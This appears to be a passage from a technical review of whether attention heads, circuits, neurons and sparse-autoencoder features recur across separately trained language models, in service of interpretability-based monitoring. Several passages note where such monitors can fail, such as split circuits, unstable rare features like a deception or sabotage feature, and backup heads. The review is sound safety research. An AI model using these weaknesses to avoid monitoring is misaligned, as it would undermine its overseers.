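Comparing the rows one at a time would separate these explanations. A researcher could measure how much better a head matches its counterpart than it matches the other heads in the layer, first at the fiftieth token and then at the fifth. Until then, scores from prompts of different lengths aren't comparable, and a stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without the prompt length.

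### What the heads write

The stability score doesn't measure what a head writes to the residual stream, but Bali and colleagues analysed the heads' outputs separately. For each head, they measured the distances between its outputs on different prompts. They then used a visualisation method, meta-SNE, to place heads with similar sets of distances near one another on a flat map. Heads from a similar relative depth clustered together, even across models with different numbers of layers. Bali and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends more on its relative depth than on the details of the architecture. However, the map provides only visual evidence, and it uses raw distances. If outputs tend to be larger in later layers, that alone could make heads cluster by depth. The map also doesn't show whether any particular head has a counterpart in another model.

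Researchers who merge separately trained models use stricter methods to pair heads, because merging the wrong ones ruins the result. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) correlates the heads' outputs on the same text. For each pair of heads, the method reorders the numbers in one head's output to match the other's as closely as possible, then records how well they agree. It then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total agreement, using each head once. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also pairs heads one to one, but compares their weights, using both the matrix that determines where a head attends and the matrix that determines what it writes.

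Either method would address two weaknesses of the stability score by preventing several heads from sharing a partner and by taking the heads' outputs into account. The code and weights for all 1,210 models are public, so other researchers could try this without training any models.

### One job divided among several heads

Even a perfect pairing method assumes that a head in one run corresponds to a single head in another. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence against this in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They examined how many heads carry the answer to a task in ten training runs of one language model.

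Their method uses pairs of prompts that call for different answers. They run the model on one prompt, but replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads with the outputs those heads gave on the other prompt. If the model then prefers the other prompt's answer, the chosen heads carried the information that determines the answer. Circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set that changes the preference this way more often than some threshold, such as 90% of the time.

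The runs were similarly accurate, but some needed one head, some two and some at least three. In the most striking pair, one run, with 99% accuracy, carried the answer in a single head, and the other, with 97% accuracy, carried it in five. The exact counts depend on the threshold, because a set of heads that succeeds 89% of the time fails the test and one that succeeds 91% passes. The threshold could easily explain a difference between one head and two, but it is less likely to explain a difference between one and five.

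The stability score could mislead in either direction when one training run uses a single head for a job that another run splits across five. If the five heads all attend to the same word and each writes part of the answer, their attention patterns would closely match the single head's, and the score would be high. A monitor that reads only the best-matching head would then miss most of the signal. If the five heads attend to different words, the score would be low, even though together they do the same job as the single head.

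It makes sense, then, to ask whether the heads' combined attention is more consistent than their individual patterns. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much attention each token receives from the whole model. For source token j, they add up

> Σ over heads h, Σ over receiving tokens i: Aᵢⱼ × ‖Wₒvⱼ‖

where A, Wₒ and vⱼ belong to head h. The last factor is the size of what the head would write from token j, so a head that looks at a token but copies almost nothing from it adds little to the total. After removing the average effect of a token's position, they compared the resulting rankings between models on 850 documents.

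They applied this to the PolyPythias runs, comparing each run with the average of the other nine at its size:

| Model size | Rank correlation with the other nine runs |
|---|---|
| 14M | 0.78 |
| 31M | 0.87 |
| 70M | 0.91 |
| 160M | 0.95 |
| 410M | 0.94 |

Comparing against an average of nine runs raises these figures, but two individual 410M runs still agree at 0.90. The agreement is also specific to the text. In a separate set of 67 models, a model's ranking correlated at 0.87 with the other models' consensus on the same document, but at only 0.02 with their consensus on a different one.

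The total attention each token receives is largely similar across training runs, even where the runs divide the work differently among their heads. Some of this similarity must come from summing over many heads, which cancels out differences between individual heads. The total also doesn't show which token the attention came from, or why. It can't replace a specialised head in a monitor, but the similarity fits the idea that different sets of components can produce much the same overall result. Bali and colleagues likewise found the residual stream more stable than the heads that write to it.

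Even the middle-layer heads partially match across two training runs of the same architecture. Maiorca and colleagues treat heads in different models as having no correspondence at all, which is reasonable for models with different architectures but too strong for two runs of the same one.

### Do the unstable heads matter more?

The instability of some heads would hardly matter if those heads contributed little, so Bali and colleagues used ablation to measure their contribution. In one run of each configuration, they set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how much the model's perplexity rose on 100 prompts. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text worse. Within each layer, they correlated the rise in perplexity with the heads' stability. A negative correlation means that removing less stable heads raises perplexity more.

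The correlations between heads' stability and their importance were small and noisy, as the researchers acknowledge, but tended to become negative in later layers. The researchers conclude that unstable heads become more important with depth, and suggest that the most important components may be the hardest to replicate.

The evidence for a link between a head's stability and its importance is weak, mainly because each layer has so few heads. Even if the two were unrelated, a correlation calculated from eight heads would often be 0.3 or more in either direction.

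| Heads per layer | Typical size of a chance correlation (standard deviation) | Size needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Testing eight layers separately gives eight chances of a false positive. If no layer had a real effect, at least one would still pass a test at the 5% significance level about a third of the time.

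The trend across layers is a better test than any single layer, but it is also noisy. In one model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, the correlation would have to fall by about 0.8 between the first and last layers to stand out from chance. Pooling all eight of the 8-layer configurations would lower that threshold to a little under 0.3. A modest trend that repeated across configurations could therefore be real, even though no single plot would establish it.

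The same models allow a much stronger test. The ablations covered heads in only one run per configuration, but most configurations have 50 runs. Repeating the ablations in every run would give 400 heads per layer instead of 8, which would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.1.

The paper is also unclear about what the result would mean. The abstract compares unstable heads with "their peers from the same layer", which a correlation within a layer can test. The results section compares unstable heads in later layers with unstable heads in earlier ones. The correlations can't support that comparison, because they have no units. Removing an unstable head might raise perplexity by 5 points in layer 2 and by 0.1 in layer 7, and layer 7 could still have the more negative correlation. The lay summary on the conference's website makes the more cautious claim that unstable heads are relatively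 more important "in some deeper layers".

Other evidence suggests that later attention layers matter less in absolute terms. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that, in GPT-2 and an image model, resetting the first attention layer to fresh random weights caused a pronounced drop in performance, whereas resetting any one later layer generally did only modest damage. If a model can lose a whole later attention layer with little loss of performance, no single head in that layer can be very important to its general performance. A head there could still be essential for a particular behaviour, but losing that behaviour would barely change perplexity on 100 varied prompts.

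Even if the negative correlation between a head's stability and its importance is reliable, redundancy alone could explain it. Suppose three heads in a layer do nearly the same thing. Removing one does little harm because the other two still do the job. Such heads are also common, so they are easy to match in other runs and count as stable. A distinctive head is harder to match, and removing it does more harm because no other head can replace it. Unstable heads could therefore look more important even if training hasn't placed the critical work in unpredictable places.

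In the ablations, Bali and colleagues found no sign that the later-layer heads that matter most are also the ones that recur most reliably across training runs. A monitoring team therefore can't assume it is safe to track only the recurring heads and ignore the rest.

### Six runs that learned the same task

Xu tested recurrence on a smaller scale, starting from a specific task. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple children's stories mixed with a retrieval exercise, in which the model reads a secret code, then unrelated text, and then has to recall the code. The model has 8 layers, 16 heads per layer and a residual stream 512 numbers wide, like one of the configurations in the larger study.

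All six runs learned the task, and Xu reports that each used different heads. In one run, the relevant heads were 3, 6, 14 and 15 in the first layer. Removing those four cut accuracy from about 96% to about 20%. Removing four other heads from the same layer, or ten random heads from later layers, had no effect. These controls make the claim much more convincing because they rule out the possibility that removing any four heads would have had the same effect.

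The finding of "different heads" is less surprising than it sounds because head numbers are arbitrary. There are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from a layer of 16, so two runs with functionally identical sets of four heads in the first layer would almost certainly have them at different numbers. The result shows that a list of head numbers can't be copied from one run to another, but it is weaker evidence that the heads do different things.

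The more useful result is that a single search procedure found the right heads in all six runs. It measures how varied each head's output is at the point where the model has to answer. Xu collects those outputs over many prompts, calculates the singular values σᵢ of the resulting table, and computes

> participation ratio = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

A head that writes in the same direction for every prompt has a ratio of 1, and a head whose output varies evenly across ten directions has a ratio of 10. Heads can be ranked by how far their ratio exceeds 1, summed over training. In the small model, this ranking identified each run's own circuit without any information about the correct answers.

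The ranking alone isn't enough in larger models. In those with around 1 billion active parameters, most of the top-ranked heads are in the first two layers and respond to content in a general way. Xu therefore adds a screen for heads that attend to the right place for the task, such as the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and then confirms the candidates by ablation. The screen works only if the researcher already knows which attention pattern to look for.

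## Heads and circuits with a known function

A role could recur in every training run even if the head that fills it is in a different layer, so average head stability doesn't show whether a particular role recurs. Researchers have looked for recurring roles mainly by testing previous-token heads and induction heads, which together do a simple, well-understood job.

### How the two heads work together

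In a previous-token head, each token attends to the token just before it. An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports induction heads in models of various sizes.

Suppose a text mentions "Mira Okafor" and later reaches the word "Mira" again. If each name is a single token, the heads produce the surname in three steps:

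1. In an early layer, the previous-token head at "Okafor" attends to "Mira" and adds information about it to the stream of "Okafor". That stream now records both the token and the one before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Mira" and a key from each earlier token. Its keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the token that came after "Mira" last time, which is "Okafor".
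3. The induction head copies "Okafor" into the stream of the second "Mira", which raises the score of "Okafor" as the next token.

The induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head because its keys depend on that head's output. Elhage and colleagues call this dependence K-composition. Several heads of each kind often contribute.

This pair is likely to appear in every training run because text constantly repeats names and phrases, and copying them lowers the loss whatever the starting weights. Trott adds that the pair's job concerns the order of tokens, which the model works with directly, rather than a category that people devised.

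### Consistent timing, less consistent layers

Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points during training. The models read ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it:

> R = Σ A(i, i − 1) / (n − 1), summing over i from 2 to n

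A perfect previous-token head scores 1. Trott followed the highest score in each model over the course of training.

In models of every size, strong previous-token attention appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in their scores. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. The trajectories of two models of the same size trained from different seeds correlated at 0.99 on average.

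The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two curves that stay low for a while and then rise will correlate strongly. For this reason, models of different sizes correlated at 0.95. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints also fall within the first 1,000 steps, so the comparison can't distinguish a rise just after step 1,000 from one somewhat later.

*Start Making Sense(s)* tracked attention heads in nine seeds of the smallest model (14M) at all 154 checkpoints, focusing on those that attend most strongly to a word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous noun. In each seed, the largest change in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the claim about timing holds at a finer resolution, at least at this size.

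The layer was less predictable. In the six-layer 14M model, previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or 4. *Start Making Sense(s)* found the same split, with the strongest head in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. This is still far from random, because if every layer were equally likely, nine heads would all land in the same two neighbouring layers only about once in 4,000 tries. A team that knew the pattern would need to check only the 8 heads in those two layers instead of all 24.

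Layer positions agreed less well across model sizes, although there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Trott also scored heads by the ratio of attention on the previous token to attention on the current token. With this score, the timing results held but the positional results did not, so how much the layer varies depends partly on the measure.

### From attention to function

The two studies may have followed many of the same heads. *Start Making Sense(s)* uses sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". The word that shows which sense of the noun is meant always comes directly before the noun, so a previous-token head would also score highly.

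In the main release of the 14M model, two heads in layer 3 looked like good candidates. One of them gave an average of 76% of the noun's attention to the word that settled its meaning. When other words separated that word from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mostly to "of", and only the other candidate still attended to "friendly". When a verb settled the meaning instead, most of the attention came from a different set of heads in layer 6.

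They also tested whether the model depends on the two heads by setting their query and key matrices to zero, which made each head spread its attention evenly. The model lost about 21 percentage points more of its original performance on the task than when they did the same to other heads in that layer. In the 410M model, which has 384 heads, doing this to six candidates made a difference of less than one point. One of the 14M heads mattered more early in training and the other later, so a team that searches too early may pick a head that later loses its role.

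These stress tests and interventions covered only the main release. For the nine other seeds, the study shows where attention to the deciding word is strongest, but not whether a head does more than attend to the previous token, or whether the model depends on it. Trott's comparison also measures only attention, as Trott acknowledges, so neither comparison tests whether the heads have the same function across seeds.

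Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing function in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They compared four training runs of a 3-million-parameter model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. For each head and each possible next token, they estimated a "susceptibility". Roughly, they made small random changes to the weights and checked whether the changes to a head that worsened the model's predictions overall also made that token less likely. If so, the head supports the token, and if they made the token more likely, the head works against it.

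In the main run, the circuit for repeated sequences consists of two previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token, and two induction heads. In an earlier analysis, the same group looked for the main patterns of variation in the susceptibilities, one layer at a time. The second-largest pattern in each layer identified the heads of this circuit in all four runs, even though the heads differed between runs.

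Wang and colleagues also computed 16 susceptibilities for each token in its context, one per head, and used them to place the tokens on a two-dimensional map. The four runs produced similar maps, with word endings, numbers and repeated sequences in corresponding regions. Wang and colleagues conclude that chance determines which head does what, but that the overall organisation is to some degree universal.

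One procedure found the circuit in every run, which is good evidence that the role recurs. However, a two-layer model can't show whether a head's layer varies between runs, since the previous-token head has to be in the first layer and the induction head in the second. The maps are weaker evidence. In the main run, a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation in susceptibility, and it mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole support or oppose a token. The four maps could look alike largely because they share that direction.

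### Two meanings of "seed" in circuit research

Papers on circuits often report results for several random seeds. The seed may set a model's starting weights, in which case the results come from separate training runs, or it may determine which prompts the circuit search uses. Many studies vary only the search seed and use the same trained model throughout. Their results measure search noise and can't show whether a second training run would produce the same circuit.

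ACDC, a widely used method for finding circuits, starts with every connection between the model's heads and MLP blocks. It uses pairs of prompts, one normal and one corrupted so that it lacks the information needed for the answer. It takes each connection in turn and replaces its signal on the normal prompt with its signal on the corrupted one. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection, and the connections left at the end form the circuit.

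In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used this method to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, one of each size. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. This is almost a pure test of induction. They ran three searches per model in each of five conditions. Four conditions used words from different frequency bands, from rare to very common, and the fifth was a control that sampled words by their natural frequency.

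Overlap here means the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. For comparison, two random sets that each contain a fraction p of all connections would overlap by about p / (2 − p).

| Model | Share of connections in a circuit | Overlap between repeat searches | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.07 |
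| 410M | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.01 |

Repeat searches within one trained model, on one task and with words of similar frequency, agreed far more than chance would predict. In the largest model, though, two circuits of equal size would still differ in about 44% of their connections. Using words from different frequency bands lowered the overlap by only another 0.01 to 0.03.

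The differences hardly affected what the circuits could do. On prompts from a different search in the same band, a circuit kept between 99% and 102% of its accuracy. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone matched the full circuits almost exactly.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy the answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six models where ablation had confirmed that the two behaviors used different components, the tests detected the difference.

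The roles were much more stable than the lists of connections. Previous-token heads were heavily over-represented in the core that all five conditions shared, while heads that attend mostly to the first token were under-represented. In the 1.4B model, the core included all 25 heads with the classic induction pattern of attention, a striking number given that people often talk about "the" induction head.

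### A baseline for comparing training runs

These 75 circuits provide a baseline for interpreting comparisons between training runs, although none of them shows what a second run would contain. Suppose a researcher finds circuits in two runs, matches up their heads and gets an overlap of 0.35. For the 1.4B model, this is close to the 0.39 overlap between repeat searches of a single run, so the two runs might well have the same circuit. For the 70M model, where repeat searches overlap by 0.80, a result of 0.35 would point to a real difference or a poor matching of the heads.

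A fair comparison therefore needs several searches in each run. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that most searches find, which also gives a cleaner circuit to compare. Their extractions took about 736 GPU-hours, even though the models are small by current standards.

The direct evidence on separate runs still comes mainly from He and colleagues, whose runs used one to five heads for the same answer, and from Xu, whose six runs each had their own set of heads. Both compared sets of heads rather than connections, which avoids some of the noise. This choice makes a large difference in the 1.4B model, where the shared core had an accuracy of about 0.12 with only its own connections intact and about 0.97 with every outgoing connection from the same components kept. A list of components can therefore look nearly sufficient for a task even if the search has missed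 most of the connections the task depends on.

### When overlap is high but the mechanism differs

Circuits with little overlap can do the same computation, but it is also possible to mistake different computations for the same one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built variants of four tasks by changing their wording, complexity or subject matter. They tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another in the same model. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

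One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Overlap did not predict these failures well. Pairs that transferred in neither direction had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

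These results are compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Rai and colleagues also tested the completion of repeated sequences, which relies on induction, and all nine of those pairs transferred in both directions. Induction seems to be close to a single mechanism, while keeping track of objects and boxes may involve several. A comparison of circuits from two training runs should therefore use exactly the same kind of prompt for both, because a difference between prompts could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between runs.

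A circuit that works well may also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of addition problems and box questions. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is the score with the whole circuit disabled. Circuits found on each task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task. A monitor built on the mixed circuit would cover two unrelated tasks, and its users couldn't tell this from the circuit's score.

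### Circuits that serve every task

Another possibility is that a circuit recurs because it contains parts that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks that mattered most. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

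These circuits were consistent across examples. In the median case, 89% of an example's components belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second search method, the gap was 5.4 points. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit lowered accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

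In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which mainly attends to the start of the text. A circuit with such components would probably seem to recur in a second training run, for much the same reason that common heads get high stability scores. MLP blocks make apparent recurrence even more likely because each layer has exactly one, so the block in layer 5 of one run always has a counterpart in layer 5 of another, whatever the two blocks compute. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits, so finding similar circuits in another run would be almost guaranteed and would provide little information about the task.

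The search method affected which circuits were found more than the task did. For the same model and task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A study that used different methods on two training runs would probably find different circuits even if the runs were identical.

Comparisons between model families also can't show how much a new random seed alone would change, because families differ in their data, design and training as well. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters decide which of two numbers is larger. Models in the Qwen family were highly consistent, with a few attention heads writing the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.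 The consistency within the Qwen family is more encouraging, although its models may share data and training methods that would help explain it.

### Backup behaviour

Much of the evidence about heads and circuits comes from ablation, which means removing a part to measure how much the model relied on it. Ablation often underestimates this reliance because other parts change their output and make up for some of the loss. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over when the main heads for a task were removed.

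Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text. The final residual stream is a sum, so it is possible to calculate how much each head adds directly to the score of the correct next token. They called this the head's direct effect. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded how far the token's score changed:

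> self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has compensated for 60% of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

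Part of this repair needs no backup head at all. The final normalisation step divides the stream by a number S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. The change in the token's score is then

> (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is only 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. These numbers are invented, but Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to small groups of MLP neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt.

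Backup behaviour also helps to explain why repeated circuit searches disagree. If two heads can each supply the same signal, removing the first head's connection changes little, because the second head still supplies it. The search therefore deletes the first connection and then has to keep the second. With slightly different prompts, the effect of removing the first connection might just exceed the search's threshold, so the search keeps it and deletes the second instead. The two circuits then have no connection in common, although the model hasn't changed.

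The same thing can happen between training runs. A head might have the same attention pattern and direct effect in both runs, but other heads might compensate for its removal better in one of them. Ablation would then make the head look essential in one run and dispensable in the other, and a team that identifies heads by ablation would conclude that the role had moved or disappeared. Researchers can guard against this by measuring direct effects as well as ablation losses, and by removing all the heads with the same attention pattern together instead of one at a time.

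## Neurons and sparse features

Neurons are easier to compare across training runs than heads. A neuron produces one number per token, so researchers can run two models on the same text and correlate their neurons' outputs. There is also some reason to expect neurons to recur, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons in a layer would change the model's behaviour, whereas rotating the stream does not.

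### Few neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for recurring neurons in the five Stanford runs of GPT-2:

1. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text.
2. For each neuron in one run, they found the most correlated neuron anywhere in another run.
3. They repeated the search after mixing the other run's neurons, layer by layer, with a random matrix that acts roughly like a rotation.
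4. They subtracted the second correlation from the first and averaged the result over the other four runs.

A neuron counted as universal if this "excess correlation" was above 0.5. Step 3 corrects for picking the best of many candidates. The head stability score has no such correction, so the two sets of results aren't on the same scale.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the test for universality. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may be rarer in larger models. Pythia-160M counts against this, because it is close to GPT-2 small in size but has a much smaller share. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

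A neuron with a good counterpart in one run usually seems to have one in all four. For universal neurons, the correlation with the best match was only about 0.1 higher in the most favourable run than in the least favourable one.

Many universal neurons are easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to one word or word fragment and is found mostly in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical feature such as negation, or a topic such as medicine.

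In later layers, a neuron's effect on the output is often clearer. "Prediction" neurons raise the scores of a related group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and "suppression" neurons lower them. Most individual neurons don't recur across the five runs of GPT-2 medium, but in every run prediction neurons become more common after halfway through the network, and suppression neurons take over at the very end.

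Gurnee and colleagues also worked out two less obvious mechanisms, though only in individual runs:

- **Entropy neurons** write a large vector that barely changes any token's score directly. It makes the stream bigger, so after the final normalisation the scores are closer together and the model is less certain.
- **Attention deactivation neurons** make a head attend to the first token. The typical head in GPT-2 medium writes a vector about 19 times smaller from that token than from others, so this effectively switches the head off.

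### When universal neurons appear

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed the five GPT-2 small runs through training, using 5 million tokens of text. The share of universal neurons was 4.7% a quarter of the way through, 5.6% at the halfway point and 5.7% at three quarters. Most of the growth came before the first checkpoint, so these measurements can't show exactly when it happened. The share also depends heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

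Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and over 90% in the last two layers. This share was lowest in layers 2 to 5.

Setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero substantially changed the model's predictions, with the largest effect in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the non-universal neurons had minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean GPT-2 small works almost as well without about 95% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, so a convincing test would remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons with similar weights.

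### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features that don't line up with single neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector h, it computes

> z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
>
> ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder W_enc determines how strongly each feature is active, and σ sets most of these values to zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is one feature's direction, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

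> ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest values of z. The dictionary usually has many more features than the vector has dimensions. For example, an SAE for GPT-2 small might have 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, for a residual stream with 768 dimensions.

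An SAE also starts from random weights, so "seed" is as ambiguous here as in circuit research. A feature can fail to recur because a different SAE seed produced a different dictionary for the same model, or because a different model seed produced a model without that feature. Most studies of SAE stability change only the SAE's seed, so they don't show whether training the model again would produce the same features.

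### Same model, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors did too. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

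These matches are very unlikely to be luck, because the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would reach a similarity of only about 0.15. But even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

The share of features that match falls as the dictionary grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 92% of features with a dictionary of 512, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768. The largest SAEs also had twice as many features active at a time, which Paulo and Belrose found lowers the share as well.

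Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should treat consistency across seeds as a standard test of an SAE, because otherwise they have to interpret the features again for each new SAE. They propose measuring consistency as the average cosine similarity between features under the best one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, scored 0.80. But they chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable score than to a typical one.

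They also give a theoretical reason to hope that SAEs can learn consistent features. If no two different combinations of k features produce the same vector, then two TopK SAEs that perfectly reconstruct enough varied data must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the features. Real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly, and in simulations, dictionaries with more features than needed were less consistent even when they recovered the true features well. Several learned features could match one true feature about equally well, and SAEs trained with different seeds learned different ones.

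Frequently active features match much more closely than rare ones. In the Pythia SAEs, the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matches, and the most frequent had 0.96. This is a problem for monitoring, because a feature for deception or sabotage would presumably be rare in ordinary text.

Studies conflict on which type of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more. One possible reason is that the older SAEs in Song and colleagues' study had many features that were hardly ever active, which lowered their average. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that differences between SAE types can be smaller than differences between seeds, and recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction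 error.

### What the unstable features have in common

Two or three SAEs are too few to distinguish a feature that recurs half the time from one that almost never does. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. The average was about 75%. Around 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training on more data made features more stable at first, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

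Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even with four times as many unstable features removed to allow for their lower frequency. The unstable features also tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words.

Although these features rarely reappeared individually, together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every SAE, so they weren't just noise. For example, suppose 20 of a model's 100 features all lie in one plane. Many different sets of directions describe a plane about equally well, so each SAE can learn a different set. In a simulation like this, features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 almost always did. So even within one trained model, SAEs can consistently find the same region without finding the same directions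 inside it. A monitor that reads the whole region would probably be more dependable than one that reads a single unstable feature.

The study also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. These SAEs had few stable features, but automatically generated explanations of those features could still score well. A high-scoring explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real, and recurrence across SAE seeds is stronger evidence.

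Training 96 SAEs takes too much compute for most teams. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive method that predicts a feature's stability from six simple statistics. A predictor fitted on one model can be used on larger models and on another model family.

### Stable features may be copies of neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied why some features recur. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed, and checked whether the features found in both closely matched individual neurons in that layer.

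| Features in each transcoder | Shared between seeds | Shared features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9.8k (30%) | 78% |
| 65k | 13.0k (20%) | 74% |
| 128k | 16.5k (13%) | 67% |
| 256k | 20.4k (8%) | 62% |
| 1M | 22.0k (2%) | 48% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only a little more than doubled the number of shared features. In TopK transcoders, many of the features that matched no neuron stayed close to their random starting directions, which helps explain why they differ between seeds.

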